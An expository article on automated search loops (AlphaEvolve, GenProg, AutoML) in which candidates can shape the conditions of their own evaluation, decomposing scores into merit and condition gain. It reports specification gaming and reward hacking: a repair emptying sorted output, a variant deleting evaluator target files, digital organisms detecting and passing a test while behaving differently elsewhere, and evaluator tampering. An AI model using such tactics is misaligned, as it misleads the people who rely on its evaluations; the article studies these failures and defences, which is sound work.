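# When optimized candidates set the conditions of their own evaluation

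## Search loops, scores and specification gaming

Automated search designs things by repeated trial. One program proposes a candidate, such as a training recipe for a neural network, a reward function for a simulated robot or a piece of ordinary code. A second program, the evaluator, runs the candidate and scores it. The first program uses the scores to decide what to propose next, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times, without a person looking at most of the steps. A human designer usually decides beforehand how long a candidate runs, on which data and from which starting point. In some set-ups these test conditions depend partly on the candidate, so a high score can come from an easy test rather than a good candidate.

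### One turn of the loop

A small problem from graph theory shows the steps. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use it to introduce AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a large language model (LLM) rewrites programs. The task is to join up 50 points with as many lines as possible while avoiding triangles and closed circuits of four lines. The traditional approach starts from a random graph, adds or removes one line at a time, and keeps whatever improves the score. AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch can search instead over Python programs that generate graphs. The detour pays off because many good graphs have a short description as code, while countless mediocre ones do not. One turn goes roughly like this:

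1. The system picks one of the better programs so far and asks the LLM for a modified version.
2. The evaluator runs the new program, which outputs a graph.
3. The evaluator counts the lines and subtracts a penalty for any triangles or four-line circuits. The result is the score.
4. The program goes into a store along with its score, and the higher-scoring entries become the raw material for later proposals.
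5. The system returns to step 1, until the budget runs out and it reports the best program it has.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, put the same loop into symbols. The evaluator is a function $E(x) \rightarrow (s(x), a(x))$ that takes a candidate $x$ and returns a single number $s(x)$, plus by-products $a(x)$ such as logs and error messages. After $t$ evaluations the store holds

$$\mathcal{D}_t = \{(x_i, s_i, a_i)\}_{i=1}^{t}.$$

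A search strategy selects one or more parents from the store, chooses what kind of change to ask for (such as a small refinement or a redesign), and may add other past candidates as examples. The LLM writes a new candidate from that material. After $T$ evaluations, the loop returns the candidate $x$ with the highest score $s$.

The designer conveys goals to this loop through the evaluator and any advice in the prompt, but only the evaluator determines which candidates win. The notation writes the score as a function of $x$ alone, omitting the time limit, data and random numbers used in a particular test. This is fine as long as those are the same for every candidate.

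### Three families of candidate

AutoML (automated machine learning) searches over ways of training a model. Traditionally, a candidate is a set of hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine search methods for training a language model with about 50 million parameters. For eight of the methods, a candidate was a list of 14 hyperparameters, and for the ninth it was the training script itself, which an LLM agent could edit freely. The evaluator trained the model for five minutes on one GPU and then measured validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better, and the starting recipe scored about 0.991.

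A recipe that ran out of memory got a score of 100, bad enough to steer the search away from it. It also failed within 30 seconds, while a working recipe took the full five minutes. Since each method had 24 hours of GPU time and no fixed number of trials, the methods that failed most often ran the most trials. Random search ran out of memory in 56% of its trials and averaged 568 trials per run, while TPE, a classical statistical method, failed in 11% and averaged 317. Despite running fewer trials, TPE got much better results.

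The second family needs some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting. In the standard picture, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length, an agent interacts with an environment: a walking robot, for instance, with a simulated floor. At each step the agent's policy $\pi$ turns the current state $s_t$ into an action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ gives the step a number. (The letter $s$ here means a state, not a score.) An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a fall or a time limit, after which the environment resets. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way,

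$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t),$$

and training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return it can expect. How many terms the sum has depends on when the episode ends. For tasks with no natural end, the usual remedy is to shrink each later reward by a further factor $\gamma < 1$, which keeps the total finite for a steady reward, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

A language model can write the reward function $R$, and the candidate is then the function's code. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an LLM writes the reward code, a standard algorithm trains a policy on it, and a separate fitness function scores the trained policy. The search loop ranks reward functions by this fitness score, not by the reward the policy learns from.

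The third family is evolved programs, and its older branch is genetic programming. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe it as a random search modeled on biological evolution: the system makes variants of a program by mutation (small random changes) and crossover (splicing two variants together), rates them with a fitness function, and makes the next batch from the fittest. Their system, GenProg, applied this to bugs in C programs. A user supplied the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which exposed the bug. A variant's fitness depended on which tests it passed, and the search succeeded when a variant passed them all. GenProg deleted, copied and reordered existing code without understanding it. This worked more often than one might expect, partly because most bugs are small.

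LLM-driven systems keep the evolutionary frame but replace the random edits with edits by a language model. According to a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce, FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and used millions of LLM samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours evaluating a candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it outside mathematics, to code for computing on encrypted data with Google's own AI chips. In that work, only top-ranked programs that also give correct results return to the store.

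Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode for most of their mathematical problems. Each candidate in this mode is a program that searches for an object, such as a graph or a packing, rather than building one directly. It has a fixed time budget of, say, 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. Each new program also starts from the best object that earlier programs have found, so the same program could score differently early and late in a run. The search loop, rather than the candidate, changes this starting point, and it does so for all candidates alike.

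### Seeds, noise and held-out data

Most of these evaluations involve chance. Training a network starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and a simulated robot may start each episode in a slightly different pose. Computers generate these pseudo-random choices from a number called a seed, and the same seed reproduces the same run, apart from hardware quirks. A single score is therefore one draw from a distribution, and another seed could have produced a different score.

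The spread between seeds can exceed the differences people want to measure. Ferreira and colleagues ran each search method three times with different seeds. The four best methods had average results between 0.9763 and 0.9785, a gap of 0.0022. The three runs of one of them, a classical evolutionary method called CMA-ES, ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829, a gap four times as wide. On its best seed, CMA-ES beat the average of every method in the main comparison, and on its worst it fell behind the average of the fifth-place method. Each seed was for a whole 24-hour search, so the spread includes luck both in training and in which recipes the search tried.

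That second kind of luck is substantial when an LLM proposes the candidates. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) went back to 36 points where a search had produced a new best program and, for each, gave an LLM the same prompt ten more times. The replays nearly always produced a program that ran, but almost never the same program, and they typically reached about three quarters of the original score.

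Noise matters more in a search loop than in a single measurement because the loop keeps the highest-scoring candidates. When many candidates are about equally good, the top scorer is likely to be one whose score was raised by noise, and the loop then builds on it.

A model overfits when it does well on its training data, the examples it learned from, by memorising their peculiarities. Researchers therefore judge the model on data held out from training. A search loop can also overfit through selection. If it picks the best of several hundred candidates by their scores on one set of tests, the winner will tend to suit those tests in particular, even if no candidate trained on them. The remedy is a further set of tests that plays no part in the selection.

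Pelleriti and colleagues checked this on programming-contest problems with both public and private tests. The searches had used only the public scores. The private tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. The 30% is a rough figure because the sample is small (30 pairings of a run with a problem), but rounding is unlikely to explain a reversal that large.

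### Specification gaming

Held-out tests help when the tests used in the search measure the right thing but are too few, so the search overfits to them. They don't help if they have the same gap as the tests used in the search. Specification gaming means scoring well on an objective as written while missing its purpose. It is usually called reward hacking when the exploit targets a reward or how it is measured, though usage is loose, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists several near-synonyms.

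MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried the program-repair system GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, reported that GenProg's repair was to "always output the empty set". According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which retells the case, the repaired program skipped the faulty code and returned an empty list whatever the input.

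The empty list passed the tests because it counts as sorted. A list is out of order only if some item is larger than the next one, and an empty list has no items. The people who wrote the tests also wanted the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but no test checked for that, presumably because no human programmer would have thought of leaving them out.

Wang and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of a true objective $r^*$ and a proxy $\tilde r$ that the system actually optimises. The proxy is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from $r^*$. Under a stricter definition, which they take from Skalse and colleagues, reward hacking occurs only where optimising the proxy makes the true result worse. The sorting case seems to meet the stricter definition too, because the original program sorted some lists correctly, while the repaired one threw every list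 away and scored higher.

GenProg did not mean to cheat, but intent does not matter for measurement. The US standards institute NIST took this position in a late 2025 note on AI models that cheat in evaluations. It held that a result is invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The same standard applies to a random mutation in a C program.

Better tests help but do not remove the problem. Weimer reports that adding tests produced a better repair, and suggests checking whether an empty program, or one that loops forever or always crashes, could pass a given test. Le Goues and colleagues point out that tests are partial by nature, so one can always construct a program that passes them but fails at something they don't cover. The problem persists with stronger proposers. Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve.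 One source was an evaluator that had to check that a quantity stayed positive everywhere but could only check it at separate points, so a candidate could pass while breaking the rule between them.

In the sorting case, every variant of the program faced the same tests under the same rule, so one more check, applied to all of them, would have closed the hole. In other loops, the test conditions can vary with the candidate. A training recipe that makes the network deeper also reduces the number of training steps that fit into five minutes. The code of a reward function may include the rule that ends the episode, and an evolved program may set its own random seed. These are candidate-set conditions, which are features of the test, other than the candidate's merit, that can change the score and whose values depend on the candidate. Two candidates with different scores may therefore have taken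 different tests, and $s(x)$ alone does not show whether they did. How does this affect the search and anyone reading its results?

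## What counts as a candidate setting its own test conditions

Let $S(x,c)$ be the score of candidate $x$ under evaluation condition $c$. The condition can be a time limit, a seed, an episode length, or several such things together. The designer usually has some conditions in mind under which candidates ought to compete. These are the reference conditions, and $Q$ is their distribution (if only one condition will do, $Q$ puts all its weight there). A candidate's merit is its average score over $Q$:

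$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q}[S(x,c)].$$

If the candidate influences the condition, the evaluator runs it under some $c(x)$ instead. The condition gain is the difference this makes:

$$G(x) = S(x,c(x)) - V(x).$$

The score is $S(x,c(x)) = V(x) + G(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the candidate's merit and $G(x)$ is the condition gain (not the return of an episode). A search loop that keeps the top scorers selects on this sum, and the score alone can't distinguish merit from condition gain.

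Merit in this sense always depends on $Q$. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares three LLM-driven search strategies on five optimisation tasks, varying both the number of separate starts and the number of iterations per start. The strategies' ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single start was the best with forty, so which strategy is better there depends on how many starts a user will run. The designer should therefore choose $Q$ before seeing any scores, since afterwards it is easy to find a $Q$ that favours a preferred candidate.

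Condition gain also differs from ordinary noise because it doesn't average out over repeats. If the evaluator draws $c$ at random from $Q$, a score can exceed $V(x)$ by luck, but the average over many repeats approaches $V(x)$. A candidate that sets its own condition brings the same condition to every repeat, so more runs estimate $V + G$ more precisely without separating $V$ from $G$. Measuring $V$ requires taking the condition out of the candidate's control.

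### How much of a winner's lead is condition gain

Suppose $V$ and $G$ are independent and normally distributed across candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for this case, with a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus independent noise. In the present notation, the expected merit of a candidate that scored $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+G=s] = \mu_V + (s-\mu_V-\mu_G)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(G)},$$

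where $\mu_V$ and $\mu_G$ are the averages over all candidates. The bracket is the candidate's lead over the average score, and the fraction is the share of the lead that comes from merit.

If $V$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $G$ has one of 2, merit makes up $1/(1+4)$, or 20%, of the lead, and condition gain makes up the other 80%. The winner of 100 such candidates scores about 5.6 points above average, of which about 1.1 are merit and 4.5 are condition gain. If the loop had selected on $V$ alone, the winner would have been about 2.5 points better than average. The loop therefore achieves less than half of the 2.5-point improvement that was possible, even though the winner's measured lead is more than twice that size.

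In this model, selection still helps, though slowly, because a higher score always means a higher expected merit. *Scaling Laws* makes the same observation but notes that its own experiments broke the pattern. When language models were optimised against a learned reward model, a separate "gold" reward that stood in for the true one rose at first and later fell, which independent normal noise cannot produce.

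A negative correlation between $V$ and $G$ makes the results worse. If their correlation is $\rho$ and their standard deviations are 1 and 2 as before, the merit share becomes $(1+2\rho)/(5+4\rho)$. It is 29% at $\rho = 0.5$ and zero at $\rho = -0.5$. Below that it is negative, so high scorers are on average worse than a candidate picked at random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies correlated cases (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it). It finds that raising the sum always raises the goal ($V$) too if the goal varies more than the discrepancy ($G$), but that condition fails here. A negative correlation is plausible because the features that make a test easy can also make a candidate bad.

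### Three routes to the condition

You can test whether a condition is candidate-set by changing only the candidate and seeing whether the condition changes. Causal influence diagrams, which draw arrows from a decision to whatever it affects, make this precise. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) formally states that a decision can influence a variable only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to the variable. For that influence to raise the score, the chain must also continue from the variable to the score. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that wherever such a chain exists, controlling the variable is worthwhile in at least one model that fits the diagram. The diagram therefore shows only that a condition gain is possible, and the size of the gain depends on the model's numerical values.

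The chain can take three routes. The most obvious is a declared setting, where the candidate's format has a field for the condition. For example, a training recipe can specify the number of passes over the data, or a program can set its random seed. Anyone who reads the candidate can see the setting, and the designer can delete the field.

A candidate can also set a test condition as a side effect, without a field that specifies it. The condition then depends on the candidate's size, speed or shape, usually because a rule in the evaluator adapts the test to the candidate. For example, a deeper network completes fewer steps under the five-minute training limit. Someone reading the candidate will not see this effect unless they also know the rule.

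An edit changes the evaluator's own code, files or memory. In one GenProg run that Lehman and colleagues describe, a variant deleted the files holding the target output, and it and all its peers then received perfect scores. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a program-search system, guards against edits by keeping the evaluator in a file that candidates cannot change. This protection does not cover declared settings or side effects.

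Whether a change counts as a declared setting or an edit depends on permission as well as mechanism. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts it as tampering when an agent alters configuration or environment variables to change what the test measures. The same change to a configuration file would be a declared setting if the designer had intentionally left that option open.

### Soft robots, tic-tac-toe and organisms that stopped replicating

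Three cases from Lehman and colleagues' collection test the definition. In one, Nick Cheney and co-workers evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots, built from small cells, to move across the ground. To save computation, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be, and it gave shorter steps to bodies with many cells because it treated them as less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which therefore got long steps. Between steps, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the energy gained from this error let the robots vibrate and drift quickly along.

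This is a clear side effect. The body is $x$, the time step is $c(x)$, and the reference condition is a time step short enough to keep the physics realistic. Under that condition, a body of only a few cells would presumably barely move, so nearly all of the score was $G$. The researchers made three changes, each affecting a different part of the formula. More damping on contact with the ground made $S$ less sensitive to the time step. A larger minimum body size removed the candidates with the longest time steps. A new calculation of the time step changed $c(x)$ itself.

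Karl Sims's simulated swimmers, in the same collection, look similar but fall outside the definition. They twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the numerical integration built up and propelled them through the water. According to Lehman and colleagues, the flaw was in the simple integration method that the simulator applied to every creature, and no creature's body changed that method. If the accuracy of the physics counted as a test condition, almost any evaluator bug would qualify and the term would stop being useful.

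The tic-tac-toe player is harder to classify. Students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could output enormous coordinates. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away, and won many games this way. Opposing programs enlarged their stored board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

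Here the condition is whether the opponent has enough memory to keep playing, and the candidate's move changes it. Every good move also changes the opponent's situation, so whether the crash differs from a strong opening depends on the designer's choice of $Q$. If the tournament was meant to compare skill at five-in-a-row, the reference conditions include opponents that stay running. Against those opponents, a stone placed out of reach only wastes a turn, so the wins were condition gain. If the tournament was meant to find robust programs, crashing a fragile opponent was a fair win. The written rules treated a crash as a loss for the program that crashed, but the definition doesn't determine which purpose the teacher had in mind.

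In Charles Ofria's experiment, candidates could detect the test but could not change it. To study how digital organisms (small self-copying programs) cope with high mutation rates, Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared. They therefore passed the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

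Ofria had fixed the inputs, so the organisms had no influence on the test condition. The test result still differed from the organism's normal behaviour, so subtracting $V$ from the score would give a large number. That number would measure how unrepresentative the test was. It would be a condition gain only if $c$ depended on $x$, so the formula for $G$ needs the causal requirement as well.

The two cases needed different repairs. For the robots, the researchers had to weaken the link between body and time step. Ofria had to make the test resemble the normal environment, and first gave it the same random mix of inputs. That helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rate-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing a single test, and half of its kind could then replicate faster in the normal environment.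 Even with inputs from the right distribution, a single test could not reliably catch behaviour that varied. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors. This eliminated the separate test and measured the organisms under the reference conditions themselves.

### Bad metrics and overfitting

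Let $U(x)$ be what the designer really wants from a candidate. The score then misses the target by

$$S(x,c(x)) - U(x) = G(x) + \big(V(x)-U(x)\big).$$

A badly chosen metric is a problem with the second term. Sims also evolved creatures to move on land, scoring each by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Many became tall and rigid and fell over, which covered a short distance quickly. All the creatures had the same ten seconds, so $G$ was zero and the whole error lay in $V$. Equalizing conditions could not fix this, so Sims changed the measurement by letting each creature settle before the clock started. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* similarly distinguishes tampering from proxy gaming, such as submitting a nearly empty file that passes a shallow format check. Its graders record every category a run triggers, because one run can do both.

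Overfitting, as in the programming contests with public and private scores, is an error in estimating $V$ from too few tests, and it arises even when all candidates face the same tests. *Scaling Laws* treats it as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. A bigger or fresher sample reduces this error, but it does not reduce a condition gain if the candidate keeps setting the condition for each new test, and it does not fix a bad metric.

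### Certificates and estimates

How harmful a condition gain is depends on what people use the score for. Packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 is a popular benchmark for program search. The circles may differ in size but may not overlap, and the score is the sum of their radii. A solution gives two coordinates and a radius for each circle, or 78 numbers in total.

*A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) includes an exact check of a packing that matches the best one on record. The check has 104 inequalities that keep each circle inside the square's four sides, and 325 that require the centres of each pair of circles to be at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. Agarwal's script verifies all 429 in integer arithmetic, without rounding, for a packing whose radii sum to 2.635983084917… This proves that a packing with that sum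 exists. A better one may exist, since the paper's upper bound is about 2.7169.

Such a score certifies that the circles fit, even if the program that found the packing had a lucky seed or ran ten times as long as its rivals. Condition gain is therefore harmless here, provided the condition acts before the packing exists, but a condition inside the check changes what the check proves.

Even a small change in the tolerance of a check can determine whether a packing beats the record. According to *ThetaEvolve*, OpenEvolve allows overlap errors up to $10^{-6}$, ShinkaEvolve allows them up to $10^{-7}$, and AlphaEvolve allows none. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports a score of 2.635983099 for its packing under the relaxed check and 2.635982839 after adjusting it to satisfy the constraints exactly. The relaxed score beats Agarwal's exact value, the best known, by about 0.00000001, while the exact score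 falls short of it. Each system applied its own tolerance to all its candidates, so no candidate set its own test conditions, but one that could choose its tolerance could appear to beat the record by loosening it.

*ThetaEvolve* also describes a larger error in AlphaEvolve's work on an inequality about functions that may take negative values. The formula should use the largest absolute value of a certain curve, but the code took the absolute value of the curve's highest point, so it ignored deep troughs. The reported bound of 1.4557 was therefore certified for a related problem, and the function behind it scores substantially worse under the corrected formula.

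Other scores estimate future performance, and a lucky condition makes those misleading. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) report both kinds of score in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. On circle packing, with a budget of $20 per method, repeated sampling from an LLM with little added machinery reached 2.63590, close to ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598, and anyone can check both packings. They also searched for scaffolds, programs that arrange a series of LLM calls to answer a question. The search tested scaffolds on the 2024 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with three attempts at each question, and the best scaffolds were then tested on the 2025 questions.

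The winners' accuracy fell by more than 10% between the two years. The later questions were probably harder, but a hand-written scaffold that takes a majority vote among several answers lost only about 5%. When the researchers ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the original questions, accuracy was lower there too, because the search had mostly picked lucky runs. Reducing the standard deviation to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts per question, at over twenty times the usual cost. Gideoni and colleagues suggest spending the extra attempts only on the top fifth of scaffolds. With this change and a more robust way of comparing scaffolds, plain random sampling found one about as good as a ten-way majority vote.

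None of these scaffolds set its own conditions, so repeated runs revealed the luck in their scores. If a scaffold had been able to fix the random seed for its LLM calls, it could have reproduced its lucky score on every repeat.

When AlphaEvolve runs in search mode, a program's score certifies the object the program found. The loop also uses that score to choose which program to build on next, so the score doubles as an estimate of how well the program's descendants will search. If a program scores well by luck, the object it found is still valid, but the program may be a poor one to build on.

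Readers can also confuse the two uses. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports new records for ten packing problems with 101 to 114 circles, at an LLM cost of under $28. Each solver had 120 seconds per problem, and a zero-tolerance checker that shared no code with the solvers verified the results. The packings are sound, and Packomania, the website that keeps the records, accepted them. But they are weaker as evidence that LLM-guided evolution works well, because Sander's log shows that the starting solver had already beaten all ten old records before the LLM proposed anything. The LLM's changes raised the total over all twelve problems in the run by about 1%.

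AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode scores a program on many problem sizes, in the hope that it works for all of them. The scores are only evidence that it does, but a proof can establish it. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) stresses that AlphaEvolve does not get from a finite set of tests to a general statement. Georgiev and colleagues describe a case in which other AI systems did. AlphaEvolve found a construction for a problem about sets containing a line in every direction. Deep Think then proved that the construction works in general, and AlphaProof turned the proof into a computer-checked one, so the result no longer depended on which sizes AlphaEvolve had tested.

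### Will a search exploit its conditions?

The argument that it will can be set out in five premises:

1. The score depends on the condition by an amount that matters.
2. The condition depends on the candidate, and some candidates get a more favourable one than others.
3. The loop selects on $S(x,c(x))$ without correcting for the condition.
4. The search can reach candidates with a high condition gain about as easily as candidates with high merit.
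5. The designer does not want the condition gain.

Premises 1 to 3 imply selection pressure towards $G$. By premise 4, the search will find $G$, and by premise 5, this is a fault.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested something close to premise 3 with learners that could change their own future data. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best immediate answer was zero for both. But predicting above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable on the next step, and so easier to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which responds only to the current error, almost never made such a prediction.

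The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, learners often gave the inflated prediction. The outer loop caused this without any change to the measure of error, because it compared learners by results that included the effects of their earlier predictions. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive is present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does it. Premises 1 and 2 make the incentive present, and a search loop is a kind of outer selection that can reveal it.

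One objection to premise 1 is that $G$ may hardly vary. If condition gain has a standard deviation of 0.1 and merit has a standard deviation of 1, condition gain makes up only about 1% of a winner's lead, and fixing the condition may not be worth the trouble. This objection is stronger early in a search than late, because the relevant spread is the one among candidates still in contention. As their merits converge, a small condition gain can decide the order. In the circle-packing benchmark, a tolerance of $10^{-7}$ decides who holds the record.

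Premise 4 can fail because the gain is hard to reach. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could raise its accuracy by changing which users stayed and what they liked. Population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training only among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%, and smaller shifts below that. Cheney's robots, by contrast, needed only to lose cells, which is among the easiest changes for mutation to produce. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution often finds a loophole simpler than the intended task. However, they chose their cases from 90 submissions to a call for surprising stories, so the collection shows that such exploits happen in many kinds of system but is weak evidence of how often.

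The objection to premise 5 is that the designer may want the candidate to influence the condition. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and its predictions fail to come true, so it has changed its own data as intended. Similarly, if a user will only ever have five minutes on one GPU, a recipe that fits more training steps into those minutes is a better recipe. The right $Q$ then fixes the time at five minutes and lets the candidate determine the number of steps, and the extra steps count towards $V$. If the user plans to train the winner for a week, the recipe may have won because of extra steps in a test that has little bearing on the week-long run.

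## How much computation a candidate gets

More training usually gives a better model, and more search usually finds a better solution. If candidates can set how much of either they get, a loop that keeps the top scorers will tend to keep the ones that used the most.

Suppose two training recipes, A and B, have the following losses after $t$ hours of training (lower is better):

$$L_A(t) = 3.0 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad L_B(t) = 3.1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}.$$

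B's loss is 0.1 higher than A's at any equal training time. After one hour, for example, A has a loss of 4.0 and B has 4.1. But if B's code sets its own training time to four hours, B reaches 3.6 and beats A's one-hour result by 0.4. With one hour as the reference condition, that lead is a condition gain of 0.5 minus the 0.1 by which B is worse.

More generally, if the rival trains for $t$ hours, a recipe that trains $k$ times as long wins whenever it is worse by less than

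$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right).$$

With four times the training, this margin is 0.5 if the rival trains for one hour but only 0.05 if the rival trains for 100 hours, so B would lose the longer test. The distortion is largest in short tests, where the learning curve is steep. Search loops rely on short tests because they run so many.

The same thing happens when a candidate searches rather than trains. If the quality of a program's random attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of four attempts is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. A program whose attempts are on average one standard deviation worse than a rival's can therefore roughly match the rival if it makes four attempts and the rival makes one.

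### Training length as a setting, a limit or a first screen

A hyperparameter search can treat the number of training steps as one more setting to tune. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* advises against this when computing power is not the bottleneck, and recommends using the same number for all trials. According to the guide, longer training should never make the result worse if researchers save the model often and keep the best saved version. A search over the number of steps would then just select the largest number allowed. Google suggests choosing the number by checking when the best version appeared in earlier runs. If it is always in the first 10% of the run, the number is far too high, and if it is consistently in the last 25%, longer training may help.

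A fixed limit matters even more for AutoML frameworks, packages that choose and tune models automatically. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) point out in *AMLB* that most of these frameworks run until their time is used up. They criticise a 2021 comparison, by a different Ferreira and colleagues, that gave six hours to one framework and one hour to another, and let a third run for 1,000 generations of its evolutionary search, however long that took. Ferreira and colleagues gave no reason for such different budgets.

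Frameworks given the same time limit can still be scored on different data sets. Truong and colleagues (2019) gave every framework 15 minutes per data set, which was enough for most of them to return a result on at least 70% of the data sets. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the missing results were mostly on hard data sets, in which case a framework could look better because it had failed on them. Each framework's speed determined which data sets counted towards its score, so the framework set a condition of its own evaluation as a side effect. *AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) avoids this by giving a framework that returns no result the score of a model that always makes the same prediction.

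Evaluators can also fix the quality a candidate must reach and measure how long it takes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 GPUs as fast as possible. Entrants are scored on time, so they gain nothing by training longer. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

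A search can also use short training runs to screen candidates. In successive halving, it might train 64 recipes for one minute each, drop the worse half, and train the rest for two minutes, then keep halving the number of recipes and doubling the time until one recipe remains and gets 64 minutes. Each of the seven rounds uses 64 minutes of training, for a total of 448, compared with 4,096 if every recipe were trained for 64 minutes. Hyperband runs successive halving several times with different initial training times, because it is hard to know in advance when a first round is too short.

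In successive halving, a recipe's total training time depends on its own earlier scores, so in a sense the recipe sets it. This does little harm because each round compares recipes that have trained for the same time. But the early rounds measure a recipe's merit after a minute or two of training, and the user wants to know its merit after an hour. In the notation of the previous section, $G$ is zero but $V$ differs from $U$.

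### What short tests favour

Short tests favour recipes that start fast. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. A high learning rate speeds up long-run progress but leaves the weights jittering around good values, which raises the loss. Lowering the rate removes the jitter almost at once, but the slower progress shows up only later. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed this effect in a simplified mathematical model and tested it on standard data sets. When they tuned the learning rate automatically over runs of 100 steps, which was fairly long for work of this kind, the tuning chose rates that were too low by several orders of magnitude.

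Short time limits also put large models and large batches (the data processed per step) at a disadvantage, because fewer steps fit into the time. In *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining*, Chavarro Polania (2026) measured how quickly this disadvantage shrinks as the time limit increases. One part of the 613-run study trained a small language model for 2, 5 or 10 minutes, with a low or high value for each of five settings. The table shows how much worse the high value did on average, in bits per byte.

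| Change to the recipe | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch twice as large | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| 8 layers instead of 6 | 0.111 | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| Wider layers | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.006 |

The two-minute figures come from a pilot with a single seed, and the others from five seeds per combination, but the trend is too large to be noise. In a two-minute screen, width would look like a serious disadvantage, though it hardly matters at ten minutes. The ranking of individual recipes also changed. One recipe led another by 0.044 at two minutes and trailed it by 0.0016 at ten, but Chavarro Polania repeated each of these tests only twice, with a fixed seed.

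It is less clear whether large models would overtake small ones with still more time. At 60 minutes, the best of four selected recipes used a larger model, but Chavarro Polania had arrived at that recipe by refining the results of the short screens, so the study could not separate the benefit of the refinement from that of the size. The same recipe had the best average after 12 and 24 hours on two different machines, while the order of the other two recipes in those tests depended on the machine.

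Google's guide gives rough advice on which findings from short training runs carry over to long ones. Choices that prevent instability early in training very probably carry over, big improvements to the model's architecture usually do, and learning-rate schedules (plans for changing the learning rate during training) probably don't. Google thinks runs of about 10% of the final length can answer many questions, but warns that the answers may not hold even for runs of 20% of that length.

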